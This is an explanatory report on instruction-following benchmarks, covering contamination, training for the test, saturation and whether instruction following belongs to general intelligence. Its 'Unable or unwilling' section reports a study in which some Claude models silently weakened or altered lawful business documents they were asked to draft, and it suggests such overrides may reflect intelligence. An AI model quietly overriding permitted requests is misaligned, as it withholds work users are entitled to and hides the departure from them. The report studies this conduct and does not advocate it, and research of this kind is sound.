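# Instruction-following benchmarks and how they withstand models trained for the test

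## What an instruction-following benchmark is

An instruction-following benchmark is a standard test of how reliably a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, does what it is asked. The tester gives the model a fixed list of requests. Each request sets a task and conditions for the result, such as a maximum length, a format, or words to use or avoid. The tester then counts how often the model's written replies meet those conditions. Developers use the scores to compare models and choose between training methods.

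This differs from testing knowledge or mathematics. A model can know a subject thoroughly and still write 400 words where the user wanted 100. A human reader can skim the extra 300, but a program that requires a strict data format may be unable to use any of the reply if one friendly sentence comes before the data.

### The parts of a request

The documentation for *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, gives a typical request. The user asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must be at least 300 words long, contain no commas, and highlight at least three titled sections in markdown, where asterisks around a phrase mark it for emphasis.

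Suppose a prompt asks for a summary with several conditions, one of which bans commas. A model writes 340 accurate words, highlights three section titles and opens with "Raymond III, Count of Tripoli". Most readers would call that a good summary, but it fails because the count's title contains a comma.

The summary is the **main task**, which is what the user wants done, apart from the conditions on how to do it. Each condition is a **constraint**, a requirement that an answer can meet or fail. "At least 300 words" is a constraint made from the template "at least N words", and the template is a **constraint type**. A benchmark maker can turn one type into hundreds of constraints by changing the number.

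A **checker** is a short program that decides whether an answer meets a constraint. The comma checker searches the text for commas, and the length checker counts the words and compares the total with 300. Neither has to interpret the text, so both are fast and consistent, but also rather easy to satisfy. Three hundred words of comma-free nonsense with three highlighted phrases would pass every checker in this example, because none of them tests whether the text is about Raymond.

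To assess the summary's quality, a tester can write a **rubric**, a list of yes-or-no criteria for that one answer. One criterion might be whether the summary mentions Raymond's time as regent of Jerusalem. People can grade answers against a rubric, but testers often use a **model judge**, a second language model that grades the answer on each criterion. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks that rely on model judges. InFoBench splits each instruction into single requirements, which the judge rates one by one. FollowBench makes a request harder step by step by adding constraints on situation, style and format.

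### IFEval

The first widely used design, IFEval, includes only instructions that a program can check, so it needs no human or model judges. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built it at Google with a co-author from Yale and introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They objected that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that model grading is only as trustworthy as the grading model. They also left out instructions with no clear standard of success, such as "write with a funny tone", because two careful people can disagree about whether an answer obeys them.

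IFEval has 541 prompts. Each prompt is the full text of a request and contains one to three constraints, which come from 25 types in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word N times |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
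| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with a given phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by adding randomly chosen constraints to plain requests such as "write an essay". Random constraints can clash, since an answer can hardly fill five paragraphs with fewer than 20 words. They therefore used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to reword the remaining prompts, then read and edited every prompt by hand. Besides adding variety, the rewording addressed the risk that, if every length constraint used the same sentence, a high score might mean only that the model handled that sentence well.

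In the first results, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, met every constraint on about 77 per cent of prompts, while Google's much smaller PaLM 2 S did so on 43 per cent. The gap showed that the test could distinguish between models, and even GPT-4 had room to improve.

The design spread quickly, and its low cost must have helped, since a tester needs no human graders or judge model. The same answer also always gets the same verdict, and Zhou and colleagues released both the prompts and the code. Four months after that release, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) included IFEval scores for a family of Chinese models. Evaluation toolkits such as Inspect Evals and EvalScope (*IFEval* page) now offer the benchmark ready-made. It has also been adapted to other languages and to images. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) mentions a version for French, Japanese and Spanish, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026)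 applies program-checked rules to requests in Chinese and English that include images. In April 2026, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) still used the original as its targeted test of whether models comply with explicit requirements.

Making the test easy to check limited what it covers. Zhou and colleagues chose their 25 types of instruction because they thought them either easy to verify or common in real use, and they presumably included the ban on commas because it is easy to verify. They listed closer ties to real-world applications among the improvements still to make.

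### How models learn to follow instructions

In its first and longest training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. A model with only this training may not follow instructions. For example, it may answer a question and then continue with more questions, as a worksheet would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. At OpenAI, they turned the model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and much later work followed their approach.

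The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model. The researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably.

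Human preference is still an imprecise signal for constraints, since a rater who compares two pleasant summaries may not count the words in either. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) described a more direct method, **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, in which a program replaces the reward model. The model being trained receives a fixed reward if the program confirms that its answer meets the stated condition, and nothing otherwise. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and constraints, for which checkers already existed. Lambert and colleagues assembled about 15,000 training prompts by combining ordinary instructions with constraints from IFEval's list of types, so the checkers that scored the benchmark could also be used to reward models in training.

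### Contamination and training for the test

A model can be trained for a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. Lambert and colleagues removed overlaps with their test suite from their training data, but the resulting model had still practised the same types of constraint that IFEval scores.

**Contamination** is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it can happen by accident: a crawler copies the benchmark's public files, a blog post or lesson discusses its questions, or a collection of training examples includes them. Some developers add the items on purpose. Paraphrases and translations also count, but a search for identical wording misses them.

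The effect on scores can be large. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models pretrained on text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, steeply at around a hundred. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a pretrained model from Baidu, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered one problem from the programming test HumanEval and then wrote out the next four in order, including their official solutions and a misspelling of "example". The researchers recovered 96 per cent of HumanEval this way. When they marked every recovered item as wrong, the model's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. The lower figure is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of those items unaided,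 but the original ranking would have misled readers about which model was strongest.

**Training for the test** means training or selecting a model in ways that raise its benchmark score more than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. This can happen even if no test items leak into the training data. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) generated training data for instructions that a short program can check, searched it for word sequences from IFEval, and found no overlap. That is good evidence that no test items were copied, but the model may still have improved mainly at following program-checkable instructions rather than instructions in general. The paper also tested the model on FollowBench, which was a sensible check because the instructions there are more open-ended.

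Choosing between versions of a model can also inflate its benchmark score, though less obviously. A training run yields many intermediate versions, and when a developer picks the one that does best on a single benchmark, its score tends to reflect some luck as well as skill. Lambert and colleagues chose the final version of their smallest model by its performance on MATH and IFEval. This is ordinary practice, and they held back a separate group of tests during development to see how far such choices had misled them.

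Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much preparing models for a test can distort comparisons even when no test questions leak. They tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU, which covers knowledge, and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models had apparently become better at taking multiple-choice tests, and memorised questions do not seem to be the main explanation for their lead. On two other tests, they had no clear advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers recast the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU.

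Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and argue that it is not malpractice. They have a point, since a model trained to follow word limits is more useful to people who set them. It becomes training for the test, as this report uses the term, when scores improve more than the skill they are meant to measure. There are signs that this has happened with IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues found that leading models of 2025, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50 per cent on constraint types that IFEval lacks.

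Other papers draw this distinction in different terms. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* contrasts "benchleaking", where test items enter training, with "benchmaxxing", where a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark without training on its test items. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "task contamination" for cases where a benchmark's practice examples, as opposed to its test questions, appear in pretraining. It illustrates the harm with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by familiarity.

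### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop being useful through **saturation**, when leading models score so close together, usually near the top, that the test no longer separates them. By 2025, according to Pyatkin and colleagues, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80 per cent on IFEval, higher than GPT-4's original score.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a measurement. They require two things of a saturated benchmark: its top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must lie near the highest level that the test seems to allow. If the models merely bunch together lower down, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. For each benchmark they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and compute

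R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, S = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference, an estimate of how far the two scores might drift apart by chance. The index S approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. The gap is 0.010 and SE is 0.034, so R is about 0.30 and S about 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, including IFEval, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on how they calculate SE. To stop very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, so 500 problems count as about 22. With all 500 in the formula, the index for MATH-500 would be roughly 0.14, which they class as low. When they checked the effect of using the full number of items, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks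 stayed in the same class, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

If a test is sound and every leading model passes it, the models may have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. But similarly high scores across models, known as saturation, can also come from contamination, from training for the test, or from a test too small to detect the remaining differences, and the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

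Anyone who builds an instruction-following benchmark has to decide whether its score should measure compliance with a short list of mechanical constraints or the broader ability to do what people ask. They also have to work out how to keep the score a valid measure of that once developers start optimizing for it.

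## Whether following instructions is part of general intelligence

In 2025 Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models, added the instruction-following benchmark IFBench to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score for overall capability. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from constraint types that IFEval lacks. Examples from Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, include putting a keyword in an exact spot and writing sentences of matching length (Ai2, 2026). Artificial Analysis has since dropped the test, but anyone who builds such an index must still decide whether to count instruction following as part of general intelligence or treat it as a separate, useful skill.

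There is no agreed definition of intelligence that settles whether it includes following instructions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and education hold incompatible views of what intelligence is, with some treating it as a single capacity and others as a loose family of abilities. The case for including instruction following therefore draws on the meaning of "general", experiments on people, and correlations between models' scores on different tests.

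### The argument from generality

A specialised system such as a chess program needs no instructions, because its makers fixed its task in advance. A general system has to take on tasks its makers did not plan for, so somebody has to tell it what to do, mostly in words. If it misreads those words, it performs the wrong task, even if it could have performed the right one well.

Dhar and colleagues propose a definition that makes this argument more exact. They define a model's generality as its average performance over the whole range of tasks it might meet:

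G(M) = E[f(M, t)], with t drawn from Q

Here M is the model, Q is the range of tasks with their probabilities, and f(M, t) is M's score on task t, from 0 to 1. When users specify tasks in words, nearly every term in this average depends on working out what the words require and then doing it. If a model fails to do this on a tenth of requests, whatever the subject, and scores zero on those requests, its average falls by a tenth, whereas a model that is weak in organic chemistry loses points only on chemistry tasks.

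*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives less support. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what its makers built in and how much practice it has had. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence on this definition, because a developer can produce it with training data. Chollet's test, ARC, gives no verbal instructions. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to infer the rule, so a system could do very well without being able to read a sentence.

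On Chollet's definition, the same instruction-following score can also mean different things for two models. A model that satisfies an unfamiliar constraint at first sight has adapted to something new, but if a model has first practised on 15,000 prompts like those Lambert and colleagues assembled, its score mainly reflects that practice.

Learning from examples can conflict with following instructions. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) tested models on prompts in which an instruction contradicted the pattern set by the examples. Every model eventually followed the pattern instead of the instruction, some sooner than others. More capable models resisted the pattern better when the instruction set a task, but capability did not predict resistance when the instruction demanded one fixed output. The link between general ability and instruction following may therefore depend on how much thought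 the instruction requires.

The argument from generality is convincing for the ability to understand a new request and act on it, at least in systems that people direct through language. It is weaker for constraints such as exact word counts and bans on commas. A model that summarises the right document in 104 words instead of 100 has understood the task. How much the error matters depends on how often users set such limits and how much they mind a near miss.

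### Evidence from people

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from prior knowledge. Psychologists usually measure it with puzzles, such as those in the Culture Fair test. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) compared it with how well people carry out new instructions. The 88 participants were aged 19 to 65 and had Culture Fair IQs from 76 to 139, a spread close to that of the general population.

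Each participant learned two sets of five rules, one for displays with animal pictures and one for displays with coloured shapes. Each rule specified which key to press for a certain kind of display. The participants read each rule on a screen for 30 seconds, with an example. The experimenters then quizzed and corrected them until they answered every question about the rules correctly. After a short practice, they worked through 40 displays per set, with about two seconds for each. They responded correctly 56 per cent of the time on average.

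The same people also took four established memory tests. In digit span, they repeated lists of numbers, and in spatial span, they touched blocks in the same order as the experimenter. In operation span, they had to remember words while checking sums. In the visual test, they judged whether a coloured dot matched one they had just seen.

| Test | Correlation with Culture Fair IQ | Reliability | Loading on the first component |
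|---|---|---|---|
| Rule task | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Spatial span | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Digit span | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Visual short-term memory | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Operation span | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The last column comes from a principal-components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 41 per cent of the variance across the six tests, including Culture Fair. A test's loading is its correlation with the component. Culture Fair had the highest loading, 0.79, and the rule task had the second highest.

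A correlation of 0.57 is substantial for two such different tests. The evidence that the rule task correlates more strongly with intelligence than memory tests do is weaker. The difference between the rule task and spatial span could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The differences from the other three memory tests were significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, but all three would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold on a two-tailed test.

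Spatial span was also an unreliable test, and unreliable scores make correlations look smaller than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Duncan and colleagues applied it to the rule task, using a published reliability of 0.87 for Culture Fair, and got a corrected correlation of 0.69. The same formula gives 0.64 for spatial span, which is almost as high.

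Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a participant got fewer than a quarter of its displays right, which happened in 28 per cent of cases. In 65 per cent of those, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end of the task. When the researchers left out every rule that a participant had misremembered, the correlation with IQ stayed at 0.57. Participants had trouble acting on rules they knew. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people must build a kind of mental program from their instructions, and that fluid intelligence is closely linked to how efficiently they build it.

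This would explain why additional rules worsen performance even when people do not need them. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, had 36 people memorise either two or four pairings between a cue and a target picture. A cue then indicated which target to watch for during the next 29 seconds, so only one rule applied at a time. All 36 recalled the pairings perfectly. Participants missed more targets with four rules in memory than with two, and the increase was concentrated in the half with lower IQs. The effect was small in absolute terms, with error rates between 1 and 4 per cent, and the two halves did not differ significantly overall.

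These rule tasks resemble a prompt with several constraints, but a person has to keep the rules in mind, while a model has the whole prompt available as it writes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports this difference in a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Models always had their earlier moves available, and several still scored near zero on the hardest picture version.

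Rule neglect is a better parallel than forgetting, because people who neglected a rule often still knew it. Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in a card-sorting test where the solver must discover a hidden rule. On the picture version, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting from it or by returning to one that feedback had ruled out.

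Duncan and colleagues tie fluid intelligence to new and complex tasks, and their participants had been given the rules only minutes earlier. Their findings therefore support testing models on unfamiliar constraints much more than testing them on constraint types that appear in their training.

### Evidence from models

Researchers can also look for a **general factor** among language models, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. The simplest version of factor analysis describes each score as

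z = λg + e

where z is a model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations from the average, g is the model's position on the general factor, and e is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. The number λ is the test's loading, which in this version equals its correlation with the factor. Its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran such an analysis on Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. The highest loading was 0.943, for the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the lowest was 0.768, for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. IFBench had the sixth-highest loading, 0.861, which means the factor accounts for about 74 per cent (0.861²) of the variance in its scores. The loadings also imply a correlation of about 0.81 (0.861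 × 0.943) between IFBench and GPQA Diamond, although IFBench tests compliance with odd constraints and GPQA Diamond tests physics, chemistry and biology.

This is the best statistical evidence for counting instruction following as part of general ability, at least as AI benchmarks measure it. It also weakens the practical case for adding the test to an index. Haznitrama and colleagues take the high loadings as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, adding another one provides little new information.

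*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025), an earlier analysis, found a weaker connection between instruction following and general ability. It used November 2024 data from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covering 1,543 models and six benchmarks, including IFEval. IFEval had a loading of 0.59 on the general factor, so the factor accounted for only about 35 per cent of the variation in IFEval scores, compared with over 90 per cent for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of professional knowledge. But competition mathematics had an even lower loading, 0.51, so excluding IFEval from general ability because of its loading would mean excluding mathematics as well.

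Federiakin also looked at residual correlations, which measure how two tests are related after removing the general factor. IFEval's residual correlation was −0.21 with GPQA, −0.16 with MuSR (a set of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries), and 0.12 with mathematics. Federiakin suggests that developers tune some models for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning.

Despite the negative figures, models that do well on IFEval also tend to do well on GPQA. The loadings alone imply a correlation of about 0.50 between the two, and the residual lowers it to about 0.41. The result also depends on how one treats guessing. When Federiakin used scores corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, IFEval's residual link with MuSR shrank to −0.11, and the final model no longer needed one with GPQA.

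The mixture of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard probably accounts for some of the difference between the two studies. The leaderboard included models with and without training as chat assistants. A model without that training may answer physics questions well and still follow instructions poorly, which lowers the correlation between knowledge and instruction-following scores. The two studies also used different instruction-following tests and analyzed them alongside different sets of other tests, and a factor depends on the tests included in the analysis.

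### What a general factor among models might be

Finding a strong factor does not establish what causes it. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size and spelling scores rise together only because both increase with age. Among language models, size could have the same effect as age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses appears to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns fitted an alternative statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. This model fitted the data better on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

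If Kearns is right, IFBench's high loading could mean mainly that developers who train bigger models also get better instruction following. That is a weaker claim than saying that instruction following and the skills other benchmarks measure draw on one ability. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing models of similar size and training, since size is only part of what a developer spends on a model.

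The 156 models also do not provide 156 independent observations, because models from one developer often share data and training methods. Federiakin adds a more basic caution from recent work in psychometrics, that a factor may summarize the data without causing anything. Dhar and colleagues go further and argue that evaluators can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming any hidden quantity called intelligence.

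Haznitrama and colleagues also found reason to doubt that the general factor in models matches the one in people. They gave ten models picture puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence. The scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, and some may have failed because they could not see the pictures properly. Still, a type of test that is central to research on human intelligence seems unrelated to the general factor in models, so a high loading on that factor does not establish that a benchmark measures intelligence in the human sense.

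### Why the link can vanish among the best models

In a selection of Artificial Analysis's scores that Ai2 published in May 2026, the leading models ranked differently on IFBench than on the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Intelligence Index | IFBench, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | between 54.3 and 58.6 |

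Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tied for second place in this group on the index, but trailed the others on IFBench by at least 15 points. IFBench was part of the index at the time, so Opus 4.7's low score on it had already lowered its index score. Two xAI models led on IFBench, Grok 4.20 with 82.9 per cent and Grok 4.3 with 81.3.

These scores look hard to reconcile with a loading of 0.861, but the two are compatible. Height helps in basketball, and in the whole population tall people are much better at it. Among professionals, who are nearly all tall, height says far less about who is best, because the remaining differences come from other things. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation in the full group, and the selected group's spread on one of the two measures is a fraction u of the full spread, the correlation within the selected group is

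r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere. Take r = 0.861 and suppose that the best models vary a fifth as much in general ability as all models do. The correlation among them is then only 0.32. If they vary a tenth as much, it is 0.17.

The same loading also allows large exceptions. Among models with identical general ability, IFBench scores would still spread about half as widely as they do across all models, since √(1 − 0.74) is about 0.51. Duncan and colleagues had the same problem in mind when they warned against comparing correlations from studies that cover different ranges of ability, so they recruited people from across the scale.

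Restricted range explains why the correlation can weaken, but the low Claude scores do not look like random scatter. The Claude range in the table includes two lighter models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so models that differ greatly in general capability scored within 4.3 points of each other on IFBench. Similarly, Google's light Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 78.0 per cent, slightly above the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that IFBench scores cluster sharply by model family. Since models in a family share much of their training, this suggests that among top models, the developer's choices affect scores more than further gains in general ability do.

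### Models that can do the task but do not follow the instruction

A more direct way to separate the two is to give a model a task it can do and then ask for something other than the usual answer. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) did this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they first asked for the correct option and then for an incorrect one. They also asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment and for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each of the three tasks had three datasets and three wordings of the instruction.

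Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the altered instruction | correct answer under the normal one)

The condition after the bar restricts the count to questions the model can answer. Without it, a model too weak to find the right option would appear to follow instructions whenever it picked a wrong one.

On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading questions, the smallest model chose the correct option 70 per cent of the time when asked to. When told to choose an incorrect option on the questions it had got right, it still chose the correct one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picking. The model had the skill the task required but almost never followed the new instruction.

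For the largest model, however, that failure rate was only 4 per cent. On one sentiment dataset, it fell from 96 per cent for the smallest model to 3 per cent for the largest. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that task competence and instruction following are distinct abilities. Their results show that a model can be competent at a task without following instructions, but within this model family both abilities improve with size, as we would also expect if they shared a general factor.

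Some results break the trend. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 78 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter model to 97 per cent in the largest, but the failure rate also rose, from 5 to 18 per cent. The set has only 180 problems, so this exception deserves some caution. Wording also greatly affected the mid-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion model had an average failure rate of 57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have obeyed some wordings almost always and others hardly ever.

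### Unable or unwilling

A model can also score low when it understands an instruction and could carry it out but does something else. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) looked for this in ordinary business work. AlShikh gave each of fifteen models 145 lawful, clear requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often a model weakened or altered what the user had ordered without saying so. Writing the document as requested and listing objections separately did not count against a model.

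Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions on 42.8 per cent of the prompts, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, and the highest of them was Google's Gemini 4 Neon, with 13.8 per cent.

Inability doesn't explain this pattern well. The 13 models with the lower average included open models, and current systems can easily draft a policy as instructed. The overrides were also most frequent where a document could do harm. In legal work, the two Claude models altered 70.8 per cent of requests, compared with 19.9 per cent for the other models. In sensitive personnel matters, they altered 66.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent. This looks like caution that Anthropic's training instilled, either intentionally or as a side effect.

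AlShikh also challenged the model on 65 of the Claude overrides, over four turns each. In about three-quarters of the cases, it admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. These admissions are weak evidence of what happened earlier, because a model under pressure may agree with the accusation. Deciding whether a draft "weakens" a policy also takes more judgement than counting words, so the exact rates depend on what the grader counts as weakening.

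When a model overrides an instruction without telling the user, the result may be worse for the user than a miscounted word limit, because it is harder to notice. But the override may also be a sign of intelligence, since a model that foresees a legal problem and quietly rewrites the clause may need more ability than one that copies the clause out. If a benchmark counts overrides and miscounts together as failures, its score can fall as models become more capable.

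This kind of unwillingness probably does not explain the low Claude results on IFBench, since a model has little reason to object to a rule about sentence lengths. A tester can check by keeping the task the same and changing what the model is told about priorities. If adding one sentence about priorities removes the failure, the model already had the ability to follow the instruction.

### The letter and the intent

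Wu (2026) made almost exactly that comparison in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions for AI coding agents, and these files go out of date. Wu built 40 small projects in which the file called for one convention and the existing code used another. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices.

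Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI even changed the existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20. Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, giving the existing code precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent, and every test passed. The agents could recognise both conventions and work with either, so the sentence changed only which source they put first.

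Before the extra sentence, a strict checker would have given the agents high marks for doing what the file said, but most programmers would have been annoyed. Claude Code's behaviour also makes it harder to call Claude models generally disobedient, because they can alter a clear order in one setting and follow an outdated one too literally in another.

OpenAI addressed this difference in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. On this view, other evidence of what someone wants can outweigh an instruction.

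This standard is harder to test than literal compliance. Suppose a user asks for three bullet points on the hazards of a cleaning product, and the label lists four hazards. A model that writes four points and explains why may serve the user better than one that leaves out a hazard, but a program that counts bullets will fail it. A tester who accepts every appeal to intent, however, would also excuse the silent overrides that AlShikh counted. Telling the user about the departure matters because the user can then insist on the original instruction.

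Instructions leave out some of what people want. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested whether AI agents meet requirements that users leave unstated, including avoiding catastrophic mistakes. The best model tested, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of these requirements in 48.3 per cent of scenarios, and the best open model did so in 27.3 per cent. The researchers contrast these results with near-perfect scores on reasoning benchmarks and call inferring unstated needs a distinct capability.

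A very hard test of general ability would also produce scores that low, so they do not by themselves show that instruction following is a separate capability. A better sign is that letting models reason for longer raised scores by only about 1.5 points at most. Even so, inferring what someone wants from an incomplete request is more plausibly part of intelligence than ending a reply with a set phrase, because it draws on knowledge of people, the task and the likely consequences.

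### Why developers want the score

Artificial Analysis chose IFBench for practical reasons, not on the basis of a theory of intelligence. Jackson told Ai2 that following instructions was "something developers cared a lot about", and that the organisation wanted to assess it explicitly. Many other benchmarks test it only indirectly, by requiring answers in a certain format. IFBench was also difficult for the leading models of the time, and its prompts came from real conversations with users.

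These are good reasons to publish an IFBench score, but they concern usefulness. Developers also care about price and speed, which nobody counts as intelligence. Ai2 has an interest in presenting its own benchmark favourably, though not all of Jackson's comments support including it in an intelligence index. According to Jackson, complex instruction following overlaps little with the abilities most laboratories are training, and rarely improves when they work on coding or tool use.

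This conflicts less than it seems to with the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, in which coding tests and IFBench all had high loadings. A correlation across many models does not show that training one skill improves the other, because a developer with more money and staff may work on both. To test Jackson's claim, researchers would have to train a model on coding alone and measure its instruction following before and after.

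Whether following instructions is part of general intelligence hardly matters for an index meant to help people choose a model. A company that passes a model's replies straight to other software may reasonably give a format test more weight than a physics test.

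## Choosing the instructions to test

Building an instruction-following benchmark means deciding where the prompts come from, what their constraints cover, how the constraints combine, and where in a conversation they appear. These choices affect how to interpret a failure. A model that uses a comma when told not to has broken a rule, but a model that produces an unworkable staff rota may have ignored the rules or may just be bad at making rotas.

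### Where the prompts come from

Logs of real conversations contain requests as people actually phrase them, but no criteria for what a good answer to each one must satisfy. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares nine instruction-following benchmarks. The largest, WildIFEval, has about 12,000 prompts from people, but its rubrics are machine-generated. Benchmark makers who rely on logs also have little control over which constraints occur together, which makes it harder to find out why a model failed.

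Experts can write both the prompt and the rubric. For their benchmark AdvancedIF, He and colleagues at Meta hired Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data and evaluation services to AI developers. Its experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. Of these conversations, 402 are single requests with at least six instructions. Another 736 test whether a model follows instructions from earlier messages, and 507 test whether it follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user writes anything. The researchers kept only prompts where a model's final answer had failed.

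In November 2025, the best model tested, GPT-5, met every criterion in 77.9 per cent of conversations, averaged over the three settings. Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard lists a top score of 86.7 per cent. Neither figure estimates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the writers kept only requests that the model they were using had failed. The test is therefore full of difficult requests, especially ones that were difficult for that model.

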